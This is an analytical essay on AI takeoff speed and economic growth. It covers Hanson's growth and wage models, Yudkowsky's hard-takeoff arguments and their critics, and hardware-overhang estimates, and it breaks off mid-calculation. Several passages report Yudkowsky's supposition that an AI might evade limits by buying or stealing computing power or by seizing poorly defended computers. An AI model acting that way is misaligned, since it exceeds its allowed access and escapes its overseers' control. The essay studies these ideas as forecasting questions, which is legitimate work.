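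A reply published by the Foresight Institute argued that the plateau would be less flat than Hanson thought. Human abilities range from housework to rocket science, and machines would need at least one decade, perhaps two, to cross that range. Robot bodies were also getting cheaper much more slowly than robot brains, so office workers might lose their jobs while manual workers were still cheaper than robots. This is a fair criticism, because Hanson's model applies one falling price to every job. Uneven progress would lengthen the period of partial automation, but wages would still fall once machines had crossed the whole range.

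### A case with three jobs

A small invented economy shows how the wage can rise and fall as machines get cheaper. It has three jobs. A person does the work of one machine in filing, 20 in bookkeeping and 30 in teaching. The number of people is fixed, and they can move freely between jobs. The daily wage and the daily rent for a machine both start at $100, and the rent halves every two years. General technology stays the same, so only the machines can change wages.

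Output is proportional to (f₁ × f₂ × f₃)^(1/6), where f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the amounts of work done in the three jobs. Doubling all three therefore raises output by about 41 per cent.

| Year | Machine rent per day | Stage | Daily wage | Daily output per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | machines start filing | $100 | $200 |
| 0.6 | $82 | the last people leave filing | $82 | $245 |
| 4 | $25 | people do bookkeeping and teaching | $103 | $310 |
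| 7.8 | $6.70 | machines start bookkeeping | $135 | $404 |
| 8.8 | $4.80 | the last people leave bookkeeping | $95 | $571 |
| 9.6 | $3.60 | machines start teaching | $109 | $653 |
| 12 | $1.60 | people and machines both teach | $47 | $1,517 |
| 14 | $0.80 | people and machines both teach | $23 | $3,035 |

While people and machines share a job, the wage falls with the rent, because an employer can always rent machines instead. Once people have left filing, cheaper machines only lower the cost of filing, which raises the value of bookkeeping and teaching. Each halving of the rent then raises wages by about 15 per cent. This complementary effect lasts seven years. When machines take over bookkeeping, wages drop, then recover briefly while people still have teaching to themselves. After year 9.6 people have no other job to move to, so wages halve every two years. With many small jobs instead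 of three large ones, wages would change more smoothly.

The rent on machines would be a better guide to future wages than past wages would be. Anyone who knew that a person can do the work of 20 machines could use the rent to work out when machines would undercut the wage. Someone who watched only wages from year 1 to year 7 would see machines making workers richer and could reasonably expect this to continue.

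Although wages fall, output per person is 15 times higher at the end than at the start, and most of it goes to whoever owns the machines and other capital. Hanson pointed out that average human income could rise quickly if people kept a constant share of the capital. The model does not specify who would own the capital, and someone with only labour to sell would be ruined.

### The 2004 essay

Hanson combined the model with a history of economic growth in Hanson (2000), in *The Next Really Big Enourmous Thing*, which announced a talk he had given to fellow economists. The essay that Finney forwarded in October 2004 has almost the same title. In it, Hanson described the past as a series of growth modes, long periods in which something doubled at a fairly regular interval:

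| Mode | What doubled | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | distance between galaxies | 10 billion years |
| Animal brains | mass of the largest brain | about 33 million years |
| Hunting | number of people | 225,000 years |
| Farming | number of people | 900 years |
| Industry | world output | 15 years, approaching 6 |

The later modes each grew 150 to 300 times faster than the one before. If the next change is similar, Hanson wrote, it should come within about seventy years and make the economy double every 7 to 16 days. He calculated this range from the six-year doubling time he thought industry was approaching. The observed doubling time of fifteen years would give about 18 to 37 days.

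He then looked for something that could cause such a jump. Land and energy account for only a small part of the world's spending, so cheap energy or space colonies could not cause one. Labour receives 70 per cent of world income, so he considered machines that can do nearly everything people do. Because these machines can be manufactured, the supply of workers would no longer depend on human population growth.

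Hanson expected uploads within about half a century. He thought programmers might take centuries to write the necessary software at the existing rate of progress. An upload, or brain emulation, is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan. He had already argued in *IF UPLOADS COME FIRST* (Hanson, 1994) that uploads could bring about a sharp transition, with rapid copying and falling wages. In the later essay he relied on uploads for the date, but any machine that could do the same work for the same price would have the same economic effect.

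Hanson illustrated the transition by supposing that it was as gradual as the industrial revolution and that the world economy was growing by 6 per cent a year in 2039 and 2040. In 2041 the growth rate would rise by no more than an ordinary fluctuation. Growth would then be 8 per cent in 2042, 14 per cent in 2043, 50 per cent in 2044, 150 per cent in 2045 and 500 per cent in 2046. Over the five years from 2042 to 2046, the economy would become about 28 times as large. Hanson warned that people who waited to see the transition before believing in it might not have time to find a source of income other than wages.

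This growth would be fast for an economy but slower than a hard takeoff, which would take minutes to months. Hanson's forecast is about economic output, and he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that it did not depend on how quickly machines became more intelligent. The first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. A billion copies of a competent engineer would transform the economy even if none of them could design a mind better than its own.

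In Hanson's account, cheap AI comes first and causes the explosion. He got this order partly by letting computer prices fall at a rate set outside the model. His ranking treats AI research like any other job, but if machines took it over early, computer prices might start falling much faster while people still held most other jobs. One variation in his paper suggests how much such feedback could matter. He let technology improve with experience of producing goods and computers, and chose the settings so that the economy still doubled every 16 years. Lowering the exponent on human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 then cut the doubling time to 13 months, and lowering it to 0.24 made growth accelerate without limit. A result this sensitive to a small adjustment is a poor basis for a forecast, and Hanson preferred the version without feedback.

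### Finney's objection

Finney's objection that economies absorb new technology slowly came from Hanson himself. In March 1998, six months before the growth model, Hanson (1998) asked in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* what a new technology would have to do to produce very fast growth. Production needs many inputs, including land, energy, specialised workers, distribution and regulatory approval. When one becomes much cheaper, the others still limit production. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would have to pay for transmission, which he thought was most of the price. Cheap computers were less useful than they might have been because few people understood both computers and the businesses that needed them.

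Hanson concluded that to raise growth dramatically, a technology would have to improve almost every kind of capital so much that even the worst investment anyone made became highly profitable. He doubted that any single technology could do this quickly, but six years later he expected uploads to do it.

The essay's 70 per cent figure is part of an answer, and Hanson gave more of it in IEEE Spectrum. Farming, mining, energy, transport and construction each make up a small part of a rich economy, so improving one of them has little effect on the total, but all of them use human time and attention. Machines that replace people would also provide the trained specialists whose scarcity had limited earlier computers.

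Hanson's answer deals fairly well with bottlenecks in human labour, but land, raw materials and regulatory approval would still be scarce. Nor does it show that firms could reorganise themselves in a year or two. His model cannot show this either, because it leaves out the delay that Finney's objection is about. It assumes that investors can produce any amount of new capital and put it to use instantly.

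In an earlier exchange between Finney and Hanson (1998), Finney suggested that laboratories might produce new ideas far faster than society could absorb them. Economic growth would then be a poor measure of progress, and anyone relying on it for warning could still see normal figures after AI had gone far beyond human level.

### How much the past growth modes can show

The doubling time of one or two weeks comes from historical data, not from the growth model, whose cautious version gives 18 months. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the human trajectory*, he was the first to look at output, rather than population, over such a long period.

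Hanson's preferred curve has three modes, for hunting, farming and industry. If the next speed-up matches one of the last three, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. The close agreement between these estimates is weak evidence because it comes from only three numbers, one of which compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of the human population. Hanson also fitted a sum of four exponentials, which was almost as accurate, with an average error of 1.8 per cent instead of 1.7. It gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Across the two curves, the estimates range from nine days to four years.

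The dates are even less certain. When Hanson fitted his preferred curve using only data up to 1900, it put the full arrival of the industrial mode at about 2060, forty years later than the complete data did. He concluded that the method was less reliable for timing than for growth rates. The growth-model paper also cites an earlier projection, which had a median date of about 2025 for a doubling time of one to two years, but growth had not become that fast by the end of 2025. The abstract of a revised version from December 2000 says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

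The early data are also poor. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* traces one well-known set of population estimates, for 10,000 to 400 BC, to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The essay mainly argues against a different theory, that growth speeds up steadily as the economy gets larger, and finds a one-off jump around the industrial revolution at least as plausible. This is closer to Hanson's picture, but one reliable jump is very weak evidence about the size or date of another. A commenter on the essay added that a series of three exponentials fits the data after 1500 very badly, and that a good fit would count for less anyway because the series has more adjustable numbers than steady acceleration.

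### Later growth models

The growth model does not depend on the historical pattern, and later economists have supported its main claim about growth. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, found that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically and reduce workers' share of income. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it. So Hanson was right that an economic explosion does not require self-improving AI, at least if machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines.

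Other work suggests that his growth estimates really were cautious. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argued that an AI workforce that can expand freely could bring back increasing returns to scale, where doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Hanson had assumed the opposite. They also considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, which his model largely leaves out.

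Economists agree less about wages. Trammell and Korinek found that wages might rise or fall. In Restrepo's (2025) model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, much as in Hanson's, and workers' share of income approaches zero. But *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that total wages in Restrepo's model end up no lower than before human-level AI. The models probably differ because output in Restrepo's eventually grows in proportion to computing power, so each extra computer is worth as much as the last. In Hanson's, each extra computer adds less output than the last, so the human work it could replace also loses value.

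Wages can also hold up if machines are imperfect replacements for people. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* describes an economy that could run without workers but where more capital still makes each worker more productive, so wages are high while labour's share of income is low. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to Restrepo's model. If even one task that growth depends on cannot be automated at any cost, human labour stays in demand however much computing power there is. Hanson's own example of customers who want human service works similarly. Wages therefore fall only if machines are good substitutes in nearly every job that matters, which cheap computing alone does not guarantee.

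Hanson also left out the difficulty of changing jobs, so workers in his kind of model move to new occupations immediately. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), displaced workers have to search for work in other occupations, so automation can cause unemployment as well as lower pay. The effect is small in the paper's modest scenario, where AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. It would matter far more if growth rose from 14 to 500 per cent in three years, as on Hanson's path, because the job a worker retrained for might be gone before the training ended.

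## Yudkowsky's case for a hard takeoff and the replies

The economy in Hanson's model grows explosively without any machine becoming more intelligent than a person. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) treated such growth as a separate subject. Hanson's equations do not include an agent smarter than every human, so they cannot show whether such an agent would invent a still smarter one. Yudkowsky had argued since the 1990s that a takeoff depends on this step, and that a soft takeoff is therefore unlikely.

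### An improver that changes

In ordinary research, people improve their tools and knowledge while their brains stay much the same. A chemist in 2000 had far better instruments and far more to read than a chemist in 1900, but the same kind of brain. An AI that redesigns itself changes the system doing the redesigning, so each gain can help produce the next.

On the Extropians list in September 1998, Yudkowsky compared three ways that intelligence could be improved. In human evolution, natural selection (B) optimises brains (A). If people took control of their own genes, A and B would optimise each other. In a seed AI, his term for a program built to improve itself, C optimises C, and he expected its growth to follow a vastly different course.

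Hanson answered two days later that cultures already enhance themselves, since they can choose what adults teach the young. He has a point, since a society that invents writing and then universities gets better at inventing. In 2013 Yudkowsky explained the difference more precisely. He argued that people benefited from farming, science and computers but couldn't use those gains to grow larger brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could use its gains to get more hardware, faster processors and better basic algorithms.

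In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky illustrated the effect of a feedback loop with a $100 bond that pays 5 per cent. After a century, someone who spends the interest has received $500 in interest, while someone who reinvests it has about $13,150. After ten years, though, the totals are $150 and $163, including the original $100, so a feedback loop with a low rate of return is easy to overlook for a long time.

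Yudkowsky also thought the loop would close completely only once the AI understood AI theory well enough to rewrite a standard textbook on it, as well as its own code. He guessed that this would happen when its design was near human level, though the process might begin earlier. This guess fits the staged order better than the threshold below human level that he had stressed in the December 2004 exchange.

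### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky often explained the idea with a nuclear pile. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. The number k is how many new neutrons one neutron leads to on average. Starting from N₀ neutrons, the number after n generations is

N = N₀ × kⁿ

so the reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows without limit if k is above 1.

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago slowly pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then steadied. Fermi then ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team stopped the reaction 28 minutes later. The average number of further fissions caused by each fission, called k, was only 1.0006, and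 at 0.9994 the reaction would have died away.

For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that one improvement leads to. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not arguing by analogy and only wanted a simple process to start from. He also noted that uranium bricks do not push the rod back out, whereas an AI might look for a way around whatever was holding it back, for instance by buying or stealing computing power.

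*Why AI may not foom*, a LessWrong essay, objects that the comparison gives little idea of how long a takeoff would last. Fermi's own pile illustrates the problem. By the formula above, a doubling takes about 1,156 generations when k is 1.0006, however long a generation lasts. About 0.6 per cent of the pile's neutrons came late, from the slower decay of fission products, and the pile needed them to keep going. If k had been 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did.

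A generation is the time between one improvement to an AI and the next improvement it makes possible. With a k of 1.0006, the number of improvements per generation doubles in about 290 years if each generation takes three months because the AI has to train a successor. If a generation takes a minute because the AI only edits and tests a piece of code, the doubling takes 19 hours. Yudkowsky's hard takeoff needs short generations as well as a high k, which is why he imagined an AI that rewrites its software or takes over existing computers without waiting for new chip factories.

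The comparison also leaves room for warning, which Yudkowsky's use of it tends to hide. Suppose people make an improvement, which leads to k more by the AI, which lead to k² more, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

At k = 0.5 the AI doubles what people achieve, at 0.9 it multiplies it by ten, and at 0.99 by a hundred. If k rises gradually, developers will see their work speed up enormously before the process can sustain itself. If one discovery takes k from 0.5 to 1.5, they will see very little speedup beforehand. Fermi could raise k slowly in his reactor because he understood neutrons, but Yudkowsky worried that nobody understands thinking well enough to know how close an AI is to sustaining its own improvement.

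### Stall or explode

Yudkowsky made a general argument against gradual growth as early as 1998. He argued that each increase in an AI's intelligence either adds enough efficiency to sustain further self-improvement or does not. He therefore expected "a series of sharp snaps and bottlenecks", with slow improvement only where people stepped in or added computing power. *Why AI may not foom* quotes a passage he wrote ten years later, which describes self-improvement as a chain of differential equations folded in on itself and says it should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM". He thought a soft takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he compared to flying through a keyhole.

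A simple equation is enough to test the claim:

dy/dt = y^a

Here y is the AI's ability, which starts at 1, and dy/dt is how fast it rises. The exponent a measures how much the pace of improvement depends on ability. If a is 0.5, an AI with four times the ability improves twice as fast. If a is 1, it improves four times as fast, and if a is 2, sixteen times. For any a other than 1, the solution is

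y = [1 + (1 − a)t]^(1/(1 − a))

| a | Ability at time t | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 2 times as long | 999 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.41 times as long | 61 |
| 0.8 | (1 + t/5)⁵ | 1.15 times as long | 14.9 |
| 1 | e^t | the same time | 6.9 |
| 1.2 | 1/(1 − t/5)⁵ | 0.87 times as long | 3.7 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | half as long | 1.0 |

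With a = 2, ability becomes infinite at t = 1, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. Any a above 1 makes ability infinite at t = 1/(a − 1), although physical limits would intervene first. For every a from 0 to 1, growth continues for ever without stalling or exploding, so steady growth doesn't depend on a single value of a, though exactly exponential growth does.

If t is in years, ability rises a thousandfold in between two and thirty years for any a from about 0.65 to 1.5. The takeoff is therefore soft across a wide range of values, including some above 1, where growth is explosive.

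The unit of time matters as much as the exponent. Adding a constant c gives

dy/dt = c × y^a

and c is the initial growth rate. If it is 100 per cent a week, plain exponential growth reaches 1,000 in seven weeks, which is a hard takeoff without any explosion. If it is 1 per cent a year and a is 2, the first doubling takes fifty years and the next twenty-five. Ability becomes infinite in year 100, and the last ten weeks take it from 500 to infinity. The takeoff is soft if human level is 1 and hard if it is 500.

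*Why AI may not foom* tries to estimate c. Suppose that in 2080, after 80 years of research, an AI equals all the world's AI researchers combined. Each year it adds one year's progress to the 80 already made, a gain of about 1.3 per cent, so its software takes more than half a century to double in quality. The estimate is useful because it starts from what researchers achieve, but it assumes that the AI's hardware is fixed. In the essay's own model, doubling the hardware doubles the speed, so with a hundred times as much hardware the AI's software would double in quality in a little over half a year.

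Yudkowsky described a similar mechanism in 2008. He imagined an AI that needs fifty years to carry out the changes it has planned, so it seems to have stopped. It then takes control of 10,000 times as much computing power. Even if it uses the extra power so badly that it works only ten times as fast, the changes take five years instead of fifty. In the equation, c has jumped while a has stayed the same.

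A reader objected that someone who cannot calculate the course of a takeoff cannot rule out one lasting six months. Yudkowsky replied by recasting his claim in terms of timescales. An astronomer who cannot predict an asteroid's exact path can still estimate how small a gap it must pass through to hit the Earth. Likewise, he thought, an AI would probably progress either too slowly for people to notice or too fast for them to follow, because the human timescale covers such a small part of the possible range. This is a better argument than the one about equations, but it treats the AI's speed almost as if it were drawn at random. Another commenter replied that people will do all the early work on AI, at a human pace, and will go on making its parts for some time afterwards. A takeoff therefore starts on the human timescale. How soon it leaves that timescale depends on how quickly recalcitrance,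 in Bostrom's sense, rises.

### Evidence about returns

*Why AI may not foom* has a helpful way of picturing this. Put all the possible software improvements in order, with those that give the most for the least work first, and divide them into groups that each double the AI's quality. If each group takes twice as much work as the last, the doubling time stays constant, because the AI doing the work is also twice as good. If the work more than doubles, growth is slower than exponential, and if it less than doubles, growth is faster. In terms of the equation, if each group takes g times as much work as the one before,

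a = 2 − log₂ g

If g is 1, doublings never get harder and a is 2. If g is 4, a is 0 and ability grows linearly.

Returns could be much worse than that. In what Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle", work w returns only log w. With base-10 logarithms, a million units of work return 6, and reinvesting those 6 raises the return only to 6.000003. Developers could then build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would accomplish little more than one. People would remain cheaper for most skilled work, and neither cheap AI nor self-improving AI would transform anything.

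In 2008, Yudkowsky answered this pessimism with an example from chess. Programs that search through possible moves need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in rating, while human players seem to gain rating roughly in proportion to their study. He thought this was because people learn the regularities of chess instead of searching through possible moves. If so, logarithmic returns are a defect of crude methods, and a more sophisticated AI might avoid them. This is a reasonable answer, though human players do eventually stop improving.

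Yudkowsky turned to evolution for evidence about minds themselves. Natural selection improved brains without understanding them, and under roughly constant pressure. Yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, is about six times as large. Humans can do things chimpanzees cannot without having brains a thousand times as large. Yudkowsky concluded that natural selection had not reached diminishing returns in improving brains by the time it produced human-level intelligence.

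This is relevant because natural selection did not become more effective as brains improved. If its constant effort raised ability linearly, then effort that grew in proportion to ability, as it might in a self-improving AI, would have produced exponential growth (a = 1). If ability was already accelerating under constant effort, a would be above 1. Yudkowsky described the record as roughly linear or accelerating. The linear reading, the more cautious of the two, supports steady exponential growth rather than an explosion.

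Even that reading needs a scale for measuring ability, and nobody has one. Yudkowsky remarked that human brains can build toys a thousand times as neat as a chimpanzee's. *Why AI may not foom* objects that hunter-gatherers have the same brains and cannot build those toys either, because much of the difference comes from education. The essay also suggests that human intelligence may be the product of several factors, such as the speed of neurons, their number, their connections and a person's inclination to think abstractly. Evolution could improve all of these together. If six factors each rise by 10 per cent, their product rises by 77 per cent, but an AI that can improve only its software might gain only 10 per cent. This objection is strong if the AI cannot get more hardware, but much weaker if its owner keeps buying more.

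The historical evidence is just as ambiguous. Yudkowsky cited the rise of the Cro-Magnons, early modern humans in Europe, as a sudden breakthrough. Hanson replied that even if their rise was sudden on a scale of a million years, their population did not grow a hundredfold in a few years. He saw sharp changes in past growth rates but not in absolute levels. Faster growth of this kind would fit his own forecast of an economy that doubles in weeks or months, but it would not support the claim that an AI could go from weak to godlike in a few weeks.

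### Engelbart and the value of small tools

Hanson also thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood what progress consists of. In 1998 Yudkowsky described the history of AI as mostly failure with a few great successes, including neural networks and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. Hanson answered that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. Lenat himself had concluded that researchers had already found most of the big wins, and he went on to CYC, a project to collect large numbers of small pieces of knowledge.

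EURISKO is also an awkward example for Yudkowsky because it shows that a self-improvement loop can stall. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall (2007) wrote that, of the attempts at self-improving programs, EURISKO and its predecessor AM had come closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted before they stopped making progress. On the other hand, Hanson's argument about small insights supports smooth progress more than slow progress. If an AI's developers can run ten thousand copies of it, the copies may collect ten thousand small insights very quickly.

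*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts from their 2008 debate. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He wrote that such bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly, and that no more than three in history had changed the growth rate of the world economy much.

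Hanson's real example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team developed a working hypertext system, and in 1968 gave a famous demonstration of the mouse, video conferencing and other technology that was years ahead of its time. If closed loops of improvement let small groups pull far ahead of everyone else, this team should have had an excellent chance of doing so. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without having displaced much. Hanson's explanation was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

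Yudkowsky attributed the failure to too little "recursivity", by which he meant the speed at which what a competitor produces becomes an input to its own further work. Hanson was not sure he understood the term. A calculation known as Amdahl's law, which *Why AI may not foom* applies to Engelbart, makes it more definite. If a tool makes a share p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

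1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

A programmer who spends 5 per cent of the time searching through code gains only about 5 per cent from a tool that searches instantly. Even if a tool makes 90 per cent of the work a hundred times as fast, the whole job is only about nine times as fast, because the other 10 per cent takes as long as before. Engelbart's team still had to do its own thinking, so its failure is good evidence against a runaway process in which people do most of the work, but much weaker evidence about an AI that can do nearly all of it.

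Hanson listed other conditions that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leaks of information, shared standards and dependence on one another's products keep competitors close together, while designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen the gaps between them. He thought the victories of farming and industry were much less one-sided than those of the earliest forms of life because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors matter but expected AI projects with different values to share less than Engelbart did with his fellow scientists. He added that an AI that takes over poorly defended computers can then defend them against other AIs.

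These conditions affect who wins a takeoff more than how long it lasts, since a whole industry can improve quickly without any firm getting far ahead. They also affect the order of the steps. If developers need one another's tools, they have to trade them, so useful AI will be on the market throughout. If one developer can improve its AI without outside help, it can keep the best version off the market. *Why AI may not foom* expresses doubt that leaks would reach research an AI does on itself. If AI depends on getting many details right, as Hanson thought, a stolen improvement may not work in a competitor's different design.

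In 2013 Yudkowsky described what he took to be roughly Hanson's view, though Hanson had not confirmed it. That view is close to the staged order and mainly adds that the whole world economy contributes far more to AI research than any single AI does. In Yudkowsky's own scenario, the first AI with lasting returns on its improvements quickly becomes much more intelligent, and by the time the easy gains run out it can, for example, predict protein structures. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised system, largely solved that problem in 2020, so at least one of the abilities he expected to come after self-improvement did not require self-improvement.

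### Specialising and buying the rest

Hall gave an economic reason to doubt that a new AI would try to improve everything by itself. The AI would do better to specialise in what it was best at, sell that, and buy the rest on the market. Other people keep improving the products it could buy, and it would have trouble keeping up with all those improvements by itself.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI can do the work of 1,000 engineers, while a million people work on better chips. If it devotes half its effort to chips, it adds the equivalent of 500 people, or 0.05 per cent, to the existing workforce. If it works on something else and buys chips, it benefits from what the whole million achieve. Making its own chips would be worthwhile only once it was a large part of the world's research effort, or had ideas nobody else could match. Anyone who describes it outdoing every supplier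 in its first week is assuming that it was superhuman to begin with.

Specialisation delays self-improvement, however, only if the AI specialises in something other than AI research. An AI that is best at accounting would do accounts, and its owners would spend the income on hardware and on software written by others. An AI that is best at AI research would do that and buy everything else, which would improve it faster than trying to make its own chips. It could also trade for the extra computing power that Yudkowsky thought could turn a slow process into a fast one. If nobody else uses its design, it may be unable to buy improvements to that design, and its developers would then have a strong reason to have it work on improving itself.

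Hall's other writings support both views of which work would come first. Hall (2006), in *Is AI Near a Takeoff Point?*, expected strong AI to appear first in corporate management, because a good decision-maker is worth at least a million dollars to a company. Most other profitable uses could make do with weaker AI. On his figures, a million dollars bought as much computing power in 2000 as a thousand dollars would in 2010, so the expensive version could arrive ten years before the cheap one. He regarded a program that learns and extends itself as the turning point, and thought runaway AI might well be the first big problem to arrive from new technology. On this account, self-improvement could easily begin before human-level AI became cheap.

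A year later Hall predicted that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of the least developed parts of the field. This was a sensible reason in 2007, but programming turned out to be one of the first kinds of skilled work that AI did well.

Hall had a deeper reason for expecting a slower takeoff. About one per cent of people become scientists or engineers, and even a brilliant one can get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking. But the scientific community has no obvious limit to what it can learn, because somebody eventually tries another approach. Hall concluded that self-improvement without limit would need a community of AIs, each as capable as a research scientist. Software is easy to copy, so once one such AI exists, creating the community mainly requires paying for computers. At the time, he estimated that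 only the ten or so largest supercomputers could run even one human-level AI. He also calculated that if Moore's law continued, the same program would run a thousand times as fast for the same money ten years later. It could then produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks without having improved itself.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who helped popularise the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), agreed with Hall that a new human-level AI would do well to use its intelligence to make money. But Afifi-Sabet's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* quotes him as expecting a radically superhuman AGI "within a few years" of human level, unless the AGI chose to hold back its own development. He reasoned that an AGI able to examine its own mind could do science and engineering at a human level or better, and so could start the sequence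 that Good described.

A takeoff lasting a few years is soft by Vinge's definition, so Goertzel is closer to Hall than his talk of an intelligence explosion suggests. His reason is also consistent with Hall's argument about trade, because if an AI's special advantage is that it can inspect its own workings, it should specialise in AI research. But an AI that can inspect its workings won't necessarily understand them. A modern neural network consists largely of billions of learned numbers, and an AI that can read all of its own may know little more than its developers about which to change.

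## Shulman and Sandberg on the cost of the first human-level AI

Hanson and Hall both expected the first machines that could do a person's work to be expensive, and the staged argument relies on this. In a talk in Munich in October 2010, Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute and Anders Sandberg of Oxford argued instead that the price would depend on whether AI developers had been waiting for better computers or for better ideas.

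### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010) begins with a forecast that several well-known writers, including Vinge, had made versions of. According to this forecast, computers more powerful than a brain will be cheap within a few decades. Programmers will then probably need no more than two decades to write human-level AI, so it will probably exist before 2060. Sandberg's summary of the talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives a version that allows three decades for the software and adds an intelligence explosion by 2070.

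Critics usually attack the step from better hardware to better software, which was also the gap in Eder's estimate. Shulman and Sandberg noted that better hardware had brought large improvements in chess, computer vision and text processing, but that better software often seemed to bring larger ones. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but AI had not improved as dramatically.

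Sandberg suspected that the real obstacle was steps that researchers have to take one after another. They need new algorithms, which are rare, and they cannot move on from an experiment until they have its result. He thought 10,000 people working for one year would probably not achieve more than 1,000 people working for ten.

The later history of language models supports the hardware side more. Ord writes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each new model from OpenAI's GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much computation for the main part of training as the one before, a millionfold increase over three steps. But researchers still had to invent the kind of network that could use that much computation.

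### Why a late takeoff would be faster

If hardware is the obstacle, developers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a large enough computer. That computer will be among the largest in the world, leaving little computing power for a second copy. The AI can then grow only about as fast as people build more computers.

If software is the obstacle, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. When they find them, a human-level AI will need only a small part of the computing power they already own. Developers can immediately use this spare computing power, called a hardware overhang, to run many copies of the AI, a faster copy or a larger version. Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed a few months later.

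The size of the overhang depends on how late the software is:

overhang = 2^(years of delay ÷ years for the price of computing to halve)

Shulman and Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff would begin slowly and a late one could be very sudden. They thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth takeoff. The late case worried Sandberg more, because decades of disappointing results would leave most societies unprepared. One response would be to slow Moore's law, but he doubted anyone would want to. Another would be to speed up work on brain emulation so that it arrived while computers were still the main limit. If neuroscience turned out to be the main limit instead, emulations would also arrive with a hardware overhang.

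### Two cases with invented numbers

Suppose the largest data centre costs $1 billion a year to run, a human researcher costs $200,000 a year, and the price of computing halves every two years. In one case, the first human-level AI needs the whole data centre. In the other, the software arrives about twenty years later, and the AI needs only a thousandth of the data centre.

| | Fills the data centre | Needs a thousandth of it |
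|---|---|---|
| Copies at first | 1 | 1,000 |
| Yearly cost of each copy | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Cost compared with a researcher | 5,000 times | 5 times |
| Copies after ten years on the same budget | 32 | 32,000 |
| Time until a copy costs the same as a researcher | 24.6 years | 4.6 years |

The first case leaves plenty of time for the staged order. A single AI that costs as much as 5,000 researchers won't replace anyone or speed up AI research much. In the second case, the developer has 1,000 new researchers on the first day. If the program can be split efficiently across the whole data centre, the developer could instead run one copy 1,000 times as fast, which would do a year's thinking in under nine hours.

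But each copy in the second case still costs five times as much as a person. An overhang can therefore suddenly speed up AI research and still be too small to threaten ordinary jobs. For a copy to cost the same as a person on the first day, the overhang would have to be 5,000, which at this rate means the software arrives almost 25 years late.

Sandberg's explanation of why software might be late also weakens his argument that the takeoff would then be sudden. If 10,000 people cannot do in one year what 1,000 do in ten, adding 1,000 copies of an AI may not speed up research much. Faster copies would be more useful, but More's point about waiting for experiments applies to them too.

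Takeoff could also be late and gradual if cheap computers turn out to be the wrong kind. Human-level AI might need specially built artificial neurons with physical connections between them, and researchers might take decades to find the right design. Ordinary chips would have become very cheap by then, but nobody would have a stock of the special ones. Software that works on ordinary chips might also be so inefficient at first that it uses up the whole overhang, but researchers could probably make it much more efficient, and each improvement would free computing power for more copies of the AI.

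### Training a model and running it

The 2010 argument assumes that developers who can barely afford to create an AI can barely afford to run it. This assumption doesn't hold for modern machine learning. Developers train a model by adjusting its billions of numbers over a huge amount of text and other data. Training takes far more computation than running one copy of the finished model, so a developer who needed a cluster of computers for training can use the same cluster to run a great many copies.

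The number of copies is roughly

copies = computation for training ÷ (days of training × computation per token × tokens per working day)

A token is a word or part of a word. The following figures are enough for a rough calculation:

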